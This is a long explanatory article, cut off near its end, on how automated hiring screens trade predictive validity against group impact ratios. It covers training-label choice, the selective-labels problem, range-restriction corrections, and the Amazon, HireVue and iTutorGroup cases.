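# Specifying fairness for automated hiring when predictive validity and equal outcomes conflict

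## What a screening system decides, and where its two goals conflict

Automated hiring is the use of software to decide, or help decide, which job applicants an employer will consider. Its central component is the screening system, which scores, ranks or recommends applicants before a person decides whom to interview or hire. Employers, applicants and regulators want this system to pick the people most likely to do the job well and to pass applicants of different races, ethnic groups and sexes at similar rates. Often it cannot fully do both, because some of the scores that predict performance also differ on average between groups. Somebody then has to decide how far the software should pursue each goal. The system's specification is the written statement of that decision, in words, numbers or code.

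### The path of one application

The best-documented example comes from pymetrics, a company that sold game-based screening to large employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

Employers sent applicants to the pymetrics platform to play 12 or 16 short online games, which measured traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. A model built for that employer's position scored each applicant's play from 0 to 1. The output was "recommend" above 0.5 and "do not recommend" below it. The models recommended 58.2% of applicants for the average position. The employer then decided what to do with each applicant, and the researchers could not observe that decision. They treat "do not recommend" as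 equivalent to rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications, far too many to read by hand. If an applicant applied to another pymetrics client within 330 days, the platform reused their stored results instead of letting them play again.

Some pymetrics clients preferred three colour-coded tiers or five bands to a single cutoff, and other systems produce a ranked list that a recruiter reads from the top. The point where the recruiter stops reading is, in effect, a cutoff. Recruiters reach further down the list in smaller pools. In earlier work cited by Bommasani and colleagues, applicants ranked in the bottom half of such pools still made the short list 18 to 31% of the time.

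*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes several kinds of hiring tools, including games. Résumé software extracts a candidate's history and matches it to the job, at roughly one résumé per second. Language models now do much of this work. Other products predict personality, or analyse what candidates say in recorded video interviews, along with their facial expressions and voices. Employers often combine components from different vendors, with a parser feeding a ranking model and a filter at the end, and an applicant can be eliminated at any stage. A parser that treats groups alike on its own can still contribute to a skewed result when it feeds a particular ranking model and threshold.

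Estimates of how many employers use such tools depend heavily on the question asked. SHRM, the US association for human-resources professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. 27% of respondents reported using AI in recruiting, and 39% reported using it somewhere in human resources. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, the latter figure was 60%. Large employers also receive more applications, so the share of applications processed by an AI tool is probably higher than 27%.

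Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives a much larger figure, 90%, for the share of US employers using AI screening tools. That figure appears to come from *Hidden Workers* (2021), by Fuller, Raman and colleagues, who surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. Over 90% of the employers in their survey used recruiting software to filter or rank candidates. Such software includes simple rules, such as dropping anyone without a degree, so the survey measured automated filtering in general rather than the use of AI.

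### Measuring prediction and group outcomes

Every selection method needs a criterion, the measure of job success that the employer wants to predict, such as a supervisor's rating from 1 to 5 or monthly sales. Validity, written *r*, is the correlation between the selection score and the criterion. A validity of 0 means that the score carries no information about the criterion, and 1 means perfect prediction. If *r* = 0.3 and both quantities follow the normal curve, about 60 of every 100 applicants who score above the median will also perform above it, compared with 50 if the employer chose at random. This improvement is useful across thousands of hires, but the score is weak evidence about any one applicant.

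The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, issued by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) and three other US agencies, accept evidence of such a correlation as one way to justify a test. They also caution that evidence good enough to support a pass/fail cutoff may not support ranking people by the same score, a distinction that matters for software.

Group difference, written *d*, is the gap between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. If one group averages 75 points on a test, another averages 68, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 10, then *d* is 0.7. The groups still overlap a good deal, because about 24% of the lower-scoring group would score above the other group's average if scores are normally distributed.

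The remaining terms describe outcomes. A selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who pass a step, so 40 passes out of 200 applicants is a rate of 20%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If 15% of a second group pass, its impact ratio is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. Adverse impact means a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whatever the employer intended. Under the four-fifths rule in the *Uniform Guidelines*, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so 0.75 would generally count as evidence and 0.85 would not. Courts do not treat the rule as decisive. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* (2026) reports that the EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review.

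A gap smaller than the rule's threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if a special recruiting drive made the applicant pool unusual.

The ratio is unreliable when the numbers are small. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, compare two firms that each select 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.67. One firm hired 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and the other hired 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed the rule in the opposite direction. Even the larger firm's gap could plausibly be luck, since the usual test statistic for comparing two rates is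 about 1.6, below the conventional threshold of 1.96. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, the same rates would give 5.2.

Sackett, De Corte and Lievens (2009), in *Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off*, show how much the ratio can vary by chance. In their example, 300 applicants, 60 of them from a minority group, compete for 30 openings. Even when the groups' underlying scores do not differ, the ratio falls below 0.8 in 24.2% of such pools. With a *d* of 0.5, which should produce a clear failure, the ratio is still 0.8 or higher in about 11% of pools. In very large pools, however, trivial gaps become statistically significant. For that reason, *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023), a study with thousands of applicants, relies on the ratio.

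Pooling results across positions can also hide adverse impact. Across all its clients, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is well above the four-fifths threshold. But Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could test individually.

### From a gap in scores to an impact ratio

Suppose scores in two groups follow normal curves with equal spread, and the employer applies one cutoff to everybody. The impact ratio then depends only on *d* and the position of the cutoff. If the cutoff is *c* standard deviations above the higher-scoring group's average, it is *c* + *d* above the other group's average. The ratio is the area under the normal curve beyond *c* + *d*, divided by the area beyond *c*.

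If the cutoff is set at the higher-scoring group's average, 50% of that group pass. With a *d* of 0.7, about 24% of the other group pass, so the ratio of pass rates is 0.48. With a *d* of 0.3, about 38% pass and the ratio is 0.76, slightly below the four-fifths threshold.

If the employer becomes more selective and passes only 20% of the higher-scoring group, the ratio falls to 0.31 for a *d* of 0.7 and to 0.63 for a *d* of 0.3, even though the applicants and the test are the same. At this cutoff, a *d* of only 0.15 lowers the ratio to 0.8, and few people would notice a gap that small on a chart of the two groups' scores. The table gives the ratio at four levels of selectivity. Sackett and colleagues tabulate many of these values, and the rest follow from the same formula.

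| Group difference (*d*) | Cutoff passes 90% of higher-scoring group | Passes 50% | Passes 20% | Passes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

So an impact ratio depends as much on the employer's selectivity as on the test. Two companies can buy the same product, screen similar applicants and get ratios on opposite sides of 0.8 because one has more openings to fill.

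Which cutoff looks worse also depends on whether the groups are compared by ratio or by difference. With 1,000 applicants in each group and a *d* of 0.3, the 50% cutoff passes 500 people from one group and 382 from the other, a difference of 118. The 20% cutoff passes 200 and 127, a difference of 73. The stricter cutoff has the smaller difference but the worse impact ratio.

The same arithmetic shows where the two goals conflict. Suppose the employer with a *d* of 0.7 wants to pass 20% of the higher-scoring group and also reach a ratio of 0.8. With one cutoff for everybody, it would have to lower the cutoff until about 90% of the higher-scoring group passed, and the screen would then do little to narrow the pool. It could instead keep the cutoff for the higher-scoring group and set it about 0.55 standard deviations lower for the other, but then some applicants with the same score would get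 different results depending on their group. Its remaining option is to change what the score measures, which may or may not reduce predictive power.

### Why people want each goal

Predicted performance matters first to the employer, but bad hires also affect colleagues and customers. Equal treatment is a separate concern. An applicant who scores 80 can reasonably expect the same decision as anyone else who scores 80, and a lower cutoff for another group violates that expectation whatever the motive. The EEOC reasoned in a similar way in 2026 when it rescinded its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action plans. According to *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission*, a note from the law firm AGG, the agency concluded that those guidelines created unequal standards for majority-group employees.

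The case for similar pass rates starts with the harm that rejection can do to applicants. Long unemployment drains savings and damages health, and when many employers buy from the same few vendors, a low score can get an applicant rejected by one firm after another. A model trained on a company's current staff can also repeat past exclusion, because its data include only people the company was willing to hire.

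The measures themselves are also in doubt. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires, and that automated tools can reject qualified people for reasons nobody can adequately explain. Employers partly agree. In the survey by Fuller and colleagues, 88% acknowledged that their process screens out qualified high-skills candidates who do not match the exact criteria in the job description, and 94% acknowledged the same for middle-skills candidates.

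Much of the disagreement is about what a gap in scores between groups reflects. If a filter penalises a break in employment that has no bearing on the work, removing that penalty can improve both prediction and the impact ratio, so the two goals do not conflict. They do conflict when a score predicts the criterion but still differs between groups, perhaps because their schooling or earlier jobs differed. Better measurement will not resolve that conflict, because people who accept the same numbers can still disagree about whether an employer should bear the burden of inequalities it did not create.

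### Why software needs an explicit target

A human hiring panel can handle this conflict for years without specifying an acceptable impact ratio or how much predicted performance it would give up to reach that ratio. One member may care most about test results and another about who is missing from the team, and they settle each case as it comes.

Screening software requires explicit decisions. For each pymetrics model, the employer picked at least 50 current employees in the role as examples of success, and this choice was its main influence on the model. Pymetrics drew the contrasting examples at random from its database. Someone also had to set the threshold of 0.5. Pymetrics aimed to reduce group gaps in every model, which required deciding how large a gap was tolerable.

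Writing the ratio into the target changes its role. Raghavan and Kim point out that in litigation, a court compares selection rates after the fact to help decide whether an employer's practice needs justifying. A developer who builds the same comparison into a model makes it an objective, which the software will then meet by any available means. For example, it could reach 0.8 by passing applicants from the group with the lower selection rate almost at random, which would raise the ratio but do little for the qualified people whom the screen had missed.

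An employer that leaves groups out of the specification still chooses an impact ratio, even if no one calculates it beforehand. If the employer asks only for the top scorers, with a *d* of 0.3 and a cutoff that passes 20% of the higher-scoring group, the impact ratio is about 0.63.

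## Choosing what the system should predict

An employer that asks for the top scorers still has to decide what the score stands for. In a screening system that learns from data, the score's meaning depends on the label, which is the recorded outcome the model is trained to predict. The developer collects past cases that pair inputs, such as the words in a résumé, with a label, such as "hired" or "not hired". Training adjusts the model's weights so that its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The model then estimates the same outcome for each new applicant.

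If a hiring model's training label is "a recruiter invited this person to interview", a score of 0.8 means that recruiters would probably have invited about 80% of such applicants. Employers tend to read the score as a forecast of job performance, which is justified only if recruiters' invitations tracked performance. An employer who instructs a language model in words instead faces the same problem, because the instruction takes the place of the label.

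### The usual labels

Past hiring decisions are the easiest label to obtain because every applicant soon has one. Experienced recruiters may also notice things that databases don't record. Models copy their judgments well. In *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, Campion (2025) reviews nearly 20 studies and reports that model scores correlate with human ratings at roughly 0.60, about as closely as human raters correlate with each other.

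That figure measures agreement with recruiters, who may be poor judges. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied recruiting at a Fortune 500 firm. Among the applicants interviewed, those the recruiters favoured were no more likely to be hired than the others, and if anything slightly less likely. A model that copied the recruiters' invitations perfectly would have reproduced their preferences and predicted almost nothing about who was hired. Decisions made after an interview are a better label because interviewers have more information about the applicant.

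Some employers have the system predict how closely an applicant resembles current staff. This suits a company that can identify its good employees but has no usable performance ratings. The vendor pymetrics trained its models this way, and a help page from HireVue, which sells automated video interviews, describes comparing candidates with top performers in the same position. But the model learns whatever distinguishes the staff from the comparison group, whether or not it is relevant to the job. If most of a company's engineers went to the same three universities, the model will score applicants from those universities higher, even though the company's worst engineers probably went there too.

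Supervisor ratings cover parts of a job that output counts miss, such as care and teamwork, and Campion lists them among the usual criteria. But each rating is one person's opinion, and that person usually knows the worker's sex, race and approximate age. Li and colleagues cite research in which managers wrongly judged women to have less potential than men. Managers also differ in strictness, so a model trained on pooled ratings partly learns which department each person joined.

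Retention can be measured from payroll records without anyone's judgment, and it matters to employers because replacing people is expensive. It is a weaker measure of work quality, because strong employees leave for better offers and weak ones may stay for years. People also leave because of unstable shifts or a bad manager. If women quit a team because its manager harasses them, a model trained on retention will associate being a woman with quitting and give female applicants lower scores. Work history can also mislead. In a simplified turnover model that Campion describes, applicants who spent a long time with a single previous employer have a lower predicted risk of leaving. Someone who could only find short contracts would be rated a higher risk, even if they would stay in a permanent job for years.

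Output, such as sales or resolved calls, is closest to what the employer pays for, but only some jobs produce a usable count, and the count depends on conditions the employer controls. Two equally able salespeople will have different sales if one has a richer territory. If managers tend to give the richer territories to men, a model trained on the sales figures will reproduce that preference.

An employer can also measure the skills that a job requires without predicting any later outcome. HireVue's *AI Explainability Statement* (2025) describes how the company's psychologists conduct a job analysis, a study of the competencies a role needs, and how the company then selects assessments of, for example, teamwork or problem-solving. This approach depends less on past performance data, but people still have to judge which competencies matter and what a good answer looks like.

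### Three failures, and what is documented about them

Amazon began building résumé-scoring models in 2014. The main account is Dastin's (2018) Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, which draws on interviews with five people familiar with the project. A team of about a dozen in Edinburgh created 500 models for particular job functions and locations, and taught each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The tool rated applicants from one to five stars. Its training data were résumés that applicants, mostly men, had sent to Amazon over ten years.

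By 2015 Amazon had realised that its ratings of candidates for software and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. The company edited the models to treat these terms neutrally, but Dastin's sources said the models might still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways.

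Deleting a term doesn't change what the model is trained to predict. If the outcome in the training data favours men, any other term that men use more often will help the model predict it. Amazon's models favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' résumés. With 50,000 terms available, nobody could list in advance every combination that indicates an applicant's sex.

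The models also failed at Amazon's own goal. They gave little weight to skills that were common among IT applicants, such as writing code, and often recommended unqualified people. The technology was returning results almost at random, executives lost hope, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. A better target might therefore have improved both prediction and fairness.

Retellings often omit the poor predictions. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* gives the risk of further discrimination as the only reason the project ended. Campion calls the episode a court case, but Dastin mentions no lawsuit. It is unclear how much the tool affected real applicants. Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates, while Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied solely on them.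 Dastin does not specify the label, so the common claim that the models learned from Amazon's hiring decisions is an inference.

HireVue's facial analysis raised a different problem because it relied on a weak stand-in for performance. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, filed a complaint about the company, *In re HireVue*, with the Federal Trade Commission. According to the complaint, HireVue said that its assessments could reveal "cognitive ability" and "emotional intelligence", and that facial expressions determined 10% to 30% of a candidate's score.

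There was no independent evidence that facial movements reveal such traits or predict success at work. In SHRM's *HireVue discontinues facial analysis screening*, Merve Hickok, a lecturer on AI ethics, said that facial analysis had never been independently validated as a predictor of success in a role. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist who studies emotion, said in Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) that a face does not on its own reveal emotion or character.

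HireVue removed visual analysis from new assessments in early 2020 and announced this in January 2021. In a press release, HireVue (2021) said that language analysis had improved so much that visual analysis no longer added significant value. In *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021), Lindsey Zuloaga, the company's chief data scientist, said that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases and about 4% in roles with a lot of customer contact. Kahn does not explain how the company calculated these figures. HireVue's chief executive told Wired that the feature had added some value but "wasn't worth the concern".

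The 10% to 30% and the 0.25% can both be correct if the first measures the weight a model gives an input and the second measures how much accuracy that input adds. Zuloaga told SHRM that people's words and facial expressions often align closely. When two inputs carry the same information, a model can put weight on both and lose little accuracy when one is removed. The weight still matters to an applicant whose expressions are unusual because of a disability or a different cultural background. Campion's later review of published research also found that facial features and vocal cues add little to prediction.

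The outside audit that HireVue announced together with the removal neither condemned nor cleared facial analysis. The company had dropped the feature months earlier, and the auditors examined one representative assessment for early-career candidates. HireVue still analysed more than words after the removal. Zuloaga said in 2021 that pauses and tone remained small factors in the models and that the company was reviewing them for bias.

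The iTutorGroup case did not depend on a learned target. The company hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC (2022) alleged that it had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, turning away more than 200 qualified applicants. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*, one woman discovered the problem when the software rejected her under her real date of birth but she got an interview after reapplying with a later one.

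The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. In the consent decree, *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, 2023), the company denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The decree also bars it from asking for applicants' birth dates before making a job offer. If the EEOC's account is right, the software worked as written and the fault was in its rule, so better training data would not have helped.

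News coverage often presented this as the EEOC's first AI hiring case, as in South China Morning Post's *Chinese tutoring firm settles US agency's first bias lawsuit involving AI software*. But Seyfarth's *EEOC's Settlement Challenging Simple Algorithm Provides Warning for Employers Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a law firm's note, notes that neither the complaint nor the proposed decree expressly mentions AI or machine learning. Software can compare a birth date with a cutoff without using either. The EEOC probably encouraged the AI description, since its 2022 announcement cited the case as an example of why it had launched an initiative on AI and algorithmic fairness.

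### Missing outcomes

Even a sensible label is usually available for only some applicants. If a company hires 100 of 1,000 applicants, it can observe how those 100 perform but not how the other 900 would have performed. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem.

One shortcut is to record every candidate without a success as a failure. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) analyses this in a formal model. As a small example, suppose a recruiter chooses in each of 100 rounds between a candidate from a famous university and one from an obscure university. The famous-university candidates would pass the interview 40% of the time and the others 60% of the time, but the recruiter prefers the famous university and interviews the other candidate in only 10 rounds.

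The records will then contain about 36 successes from the famous university (40% of 90) and 6 from the obscure one (60% of 10). A model trained on these records will favour the famous university in every round, so it will be more biased than the recruiter, who chose the obscure one 10 times.

Now suppose the recruiter is less consistent and interviews the obscure-university candidate in 45 rounds. The records will show 27 successes from the obscure university and 22 from the famous one. The model will favour the stronger candidate every time, even though the recruiter still picks the weaker one more often.

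In this example, the model favours the stronger candidates when *q* × *p*₁ is greater than (1 − *q*) × *p*₀, where *q* is the share of rounds in which the recruiter picks the stronger candidate, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the stronger and weaker candidates' chances of passing. With chances of 60% and 40%, *q* has to exceed 40%. Cowgill (2019) reaches the same general conclusion in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, that an algorithm can remove bias in past human decisions only if those decisions were noisy enough. Otherwise it will preserve the bias or make it worse. Cowgill therefore warns that experts may be a poor source of training labels if they are too consistent.

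If the company also records who was interviewed, the model can compare pass rates among interviewees, which are 60% and 40%, and rank the two universities correctly. This assumes that interviewed candidates resemble those with similar résumés who were rejected without an interview. That would be false if the recruiter had interviewed people from the obscure university only when something outside the data impressed him.

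Li and colleagues could test whether screeners saw quality that the data missed, because the firm they studied assigned applicants at random to screeners, some of whom were stricter than others. If screeners did see such quality, the applicants picked by strict screeners should have done better in later interviews than those picked by lenient ones. They did not, which supports using the results of interviewed applicants to estimate how similar applicants who were not interviewed would have done.

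### Biased criteria

Complete data will not help if the outcome is biased. Suppose a company employs equal numbers of men and women who do the job equally well, but supervisors rate women half a standard deviation lower for the same work. A score that only identifies a person's sex would have zero correlation with true performance but a correlation of 0.25/√1.0625, or about 0.24, with the ratings.

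Campion gives about 0.20 as the typical correlation between mental ability tests and job performance, before statistical corrections. So a score that measures only sex could get a respectable result in a validation study. Testing the score on new employees would not reveal the problem if the same supervisors rated them the same way.

Biased ratings can also make an accurate score look unfair. If a score measured true performance perfectly, men and women would get the same scores on average, but women would receive lower ratings than their scores predicted. An analyst who trusted the ratings would conclude that the score favoured women.

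It is hard to know how common this is without a better measure of performance. Campion considers it urgent to research how to tell whether group differences in past hiring data reflect bias or real differences in skill. He proposes presuming that the data are unbiased until research shows otherwise. He reasonably points out that a difference alone does not prove bias, but his presumption is a risky default for a developer. An employer with only a few dozen ratings from each group will often fail to detect a modest bias, and the model will then apply it to thousands of applicants.

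### Evidence that a better target can help both goals

Despite these problems, a learned model may still do better than the recruiters it replaces. Cowgill tested this at a large company hiring software engineers. The company trained a model to predict which candidates would pass its interviews, then used it to override experienced screeners' decisions for randomly chosen candidates. Interviewers did not know how each candidate had been selected.

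Candidates picked only by the model were 14% more likely to pass the interview and receive an offer than candidates picked by both the model and the screeners. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer, and those hired were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The model increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without referrals. As Cowgill's theory predicts, the gains came mainly from candidates whom recruiters had judged inconsistently.

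The label in this experiment was still a human decision, but it was made by interviewers who had met the candidates, and the productivity data provided a separate check. Cowgill also found that a model's weights can mislead people about its effects. A model that deducts points for inexperience may still help inexperienced applicants if recruiters had penalised inexperience more heavily.

Li and colleagues compared two models using records of applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Both models predicted whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. One, a conventional supervised model, selected the applicants with the highest predicted chance. The other, an exploring model, added a bonus for uncertainty so that it could learn about kinds of applicants the firm had rarely interviewed. For example, it might select an applicant with an estimated chance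 of 18%, plus or minus 6 points, over one with 20%, plus or minus 2.

| Who selects for interview | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Estimated share of those selected who would be hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring model improved on the recruiters in both prediction and representation. There was still a trade-off between the two models, because the supervised model had a somewhat higher hiring rate but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. Both models used the same label, so a good label does not by itself determine how many applicants from each group are selected.

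These results are estimates from past data, and the firm did not use either model to choose real interviewees. Being hired is also an imperfect measure of performance, because interviewers can be biased too. For a small subset of hires, job ratings and promotion records were more positively correlated with these two models' scores than with the scores of a model trained to copy recruiters.

*Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2008) examines a national retailer whose 1,363 stores switched from informal screening to a computerised job test over about a year. The test raised new hires' median tenure by 10% or more, with similar gains for minority and other hires. Minority applicants scored lower on average, but minority hiring did not measurably change. Autor and Scarborough's most plausible explanation is that the informal screening had already reflected the same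 average differences, without bias, and that the test mainly made judgments about individuals more precise. The effect of a new test on group outcomes therefore depends partly on the screening it replaces.

A better way of collecting information can help even if people still make the decision. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel report an experiment in which a recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire. AI-led interviews increased job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and the number of people still employed after 30 days by 17%. The transcripts suggest that this was because the AI interviews drew out more information relevant to hiring. However, 30 days is a short period, and these results do not measure gaps between groups.

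Field experiments by Avery and co-authors found that using AI to assess applicants narrowed the gap between women's and men's rates of completing an application. Survey evidence suggested that women expected less bias from AI. Showing the AI scores to human evaluators also closed a gap in their assessments that otherwise disadvantaged women. The way an employer assesses people can therefore change who applies, an effect it would miss if it looked only at the model's output.

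### Checks for a proposed target

The first step is to complete the sentence "This score estimates the chance or amount of...". A usable answer names a recorded event, such as "remaining employed after 12 months". "Being a good fit" does not say what anyone would measure. The following checks can then expose most of the problems described above:

- Count how many people in each group have a recorded outcome, and find out what the developer did with the rest. If rejected applicants appear as failures, the model will learn from the earlier rejections.
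- Make sure the training data include people who did the job badly as well as people who did it well. Otherwise the model may only learn what the company's employees have in common.
- List everything else that affects the outcome, such as the manager, shift or sales territory, and check whether the groups had similar conditions.
- Compare the outcome with a second measure from a different source. If women receive lower ratings than men but sell as much in comparable territories, the employer should investigate the ratings before training a model on them.
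- After removing sensitive terms, try to predict sex or race from the remaining inputs. If this works, the model can still use that information.
- Ask how much accuracy the model would lose without each type of input. A controversial input that adds almost nothing is hard to justify.
- Submit the same application twice, changing only a protected detail such as the date of birth. This can reveal an explicit rule like the one alleged at iTutorGroup, but it may miss a model that infers age from graduation dates or job history.
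- If the employer can afford it, interview a small random sample of low-scoring applicants. Their results will provide evidence about people whom the system would otherwise reject without ever learning whether it was wrong.

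## Estimating what equal outcomes cost in predicted performance

An employer that has chosen a target can estimate how much predicted performance it would lose by passing groups at more similar rates. Personnel psychologists have studied this tradeoff for decades, mostly for Black and White applicants in the United States and for established methods such as tests and interviews. They used to estimate that the loss was large, but newer estimates are much smaller, though researchers still disagree about its size.

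The older view, known as the diversity–validity dilemma, is that the methods that predict performance best also tend to have the most adverse impact. Ployhart and Holtz, and Pyburn, Ployhart and Kravitz, wrote about it in 2008, and *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* (Rottman, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) gives this summary of it. The standard example was the cognitive ability test, which measures general reasoning with verbal, numerical and similar problems. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary of selection research gave such tests a validity of 0.51, among the highest of any method. White applicants score much higher on them than Black applicants on average. An employer could give the test less weight or set a very low cutoff, but on those figures it would lose much of the predictive benefit.

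### The revised estimates

In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021, in print 2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues re-examined the meta-analyses behind that summary, which pool the results of many earlier studies. They concluded that a routine statistical correction had inflated many of the published validities. They estimated a validity of 0.31 for cognitive ability tests. Structured interviews, which ask every applicant the same job-related questions and score the answers on a common scale, moved into first place at 0.42.

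The table gives the old and new validities for the main methods, as listed in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The "low end" is a validity that the method should exceed in about nine settings out of ten. A positive *d* means White people score higher on average.

| Method | *r*, 1998 | *r*, revised | Low end of revised *r* | Black–White *d* |
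|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Biodata, empirically keyed | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Assessment centre | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Situational judgment test (knowledge) | – | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
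| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 | −0.07 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.32 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.49 |

Biodata are questions about a person's background and past behaviour, and "empirically keyed" means that the scoring favours answers associated with good performance in earlier data. In a work sample, applicants do part of the job. In an assessment centre, they do simulated tasks while trained assessors watch. In a situational judgment test, they say how best to respond to a described work problem.

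These figures don't fit the old dilemma well, because the method with the highest validity has one of the smaller group differences, and the one with the largest group difference has only middling validity. Years of experience, which résumé software can easily filter on, does badly on both measures, with almost no predictive value and a *d* of 0.49.

The values of *d* are less certain than they look because some come from current employees or mixed samples, and the figure for job knowledge tests comes entirely from employees. Bobko and Roth (2013) point out that many of the distortions that affect validities also affect *d*. For example, if an employer interviews only people who passed a test, the gap between groups will usually be smaller among interviewees than among all applicants. The true *d* for interviews used as a first screen could therefore be higher than 0.23.

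### Range restriction, the correction behind the revision

The selective-labels problem also distorts estimates of validity, through what psychologists call range restriction. Suppose an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test and so can observe performance only among them. Test scores vary less among these employees than among all applicants, which lowers the correlation between scores and performance.

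The usual correction starts from *U*, the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired. If *r* is the observed correlation, the estimate for all applicants is

*U* × *r* / √(1 + (*U*² − 1) × *r*²).

Hiring only from the top half of test scorers reduces the standard deviation of scores to 0.60 of its original value, so *U* is 1.67. Correcting for this raises an observed correlation of 0.25 to 0.40.

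Few validation studies report *U*, so meta-analysts applied the average from those few to all the studies. Sackett and colleagues object that those few were unusual. Computing *U* requires applicants' scores, so it generally comes from studies that tested applicants. But in most of the meta-analyses Sackett and colleagues examined, around 80% of the studies were concurrent, meaning that researchers tested existing employees, whom the company had hired in some other way, perhaps by interview.

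Hiring by interview narrows the range of test scores only if interview and test scores are correlated. If their correlation is *ρ*, and the standard deviation of interview scores among those hired is *u* times that among applicants, the standard deviation of test scores is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*² × (1 − *u*²)). With *ρ* = 0.5 and the top half hired, this factor is 0.92, and correcting for it raises the test's observed correlation with job performance only from 0.25 to 0.27. Even 0.5 is a high estimate for *ρ*, because Sackett and colleagues found no correlation above 0.5 between different kinds of selection method.

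The choice of correction can therefore change the result considerably. In one European meta-analysis of ability tests, the researchers had *U* for only 20 of 120 studies, with an average of 1.61. They applied that average to all 120 and also corrected for unreliable performance ratings, which raised the mean validity from 0.29 to 0.62, even though 78% of the studies had tested current employees.

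Both sides accept the correction for unreliable ratings. Two supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and this noise lowers any correlation with their ratings. Dividing the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability removes the effect. The revision uses a reliability of 0.60, so a published validity of 0.42 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33 with the ratings an employer has on file.

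### Objections to the revision

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, rejected the advice to leave concurrent studies uncorrected. They argued that some restriction must have occurred unless employers had hired everyone at random or the selection methods were completely uncorrelated. Sackett and his co-authors don't deny this, but they reply that the studies rarely report the information needed for a correction, that omitting it usually causes a small underestimate, and that borrowing a large *U* from another kind of study can cause a large overestimate.

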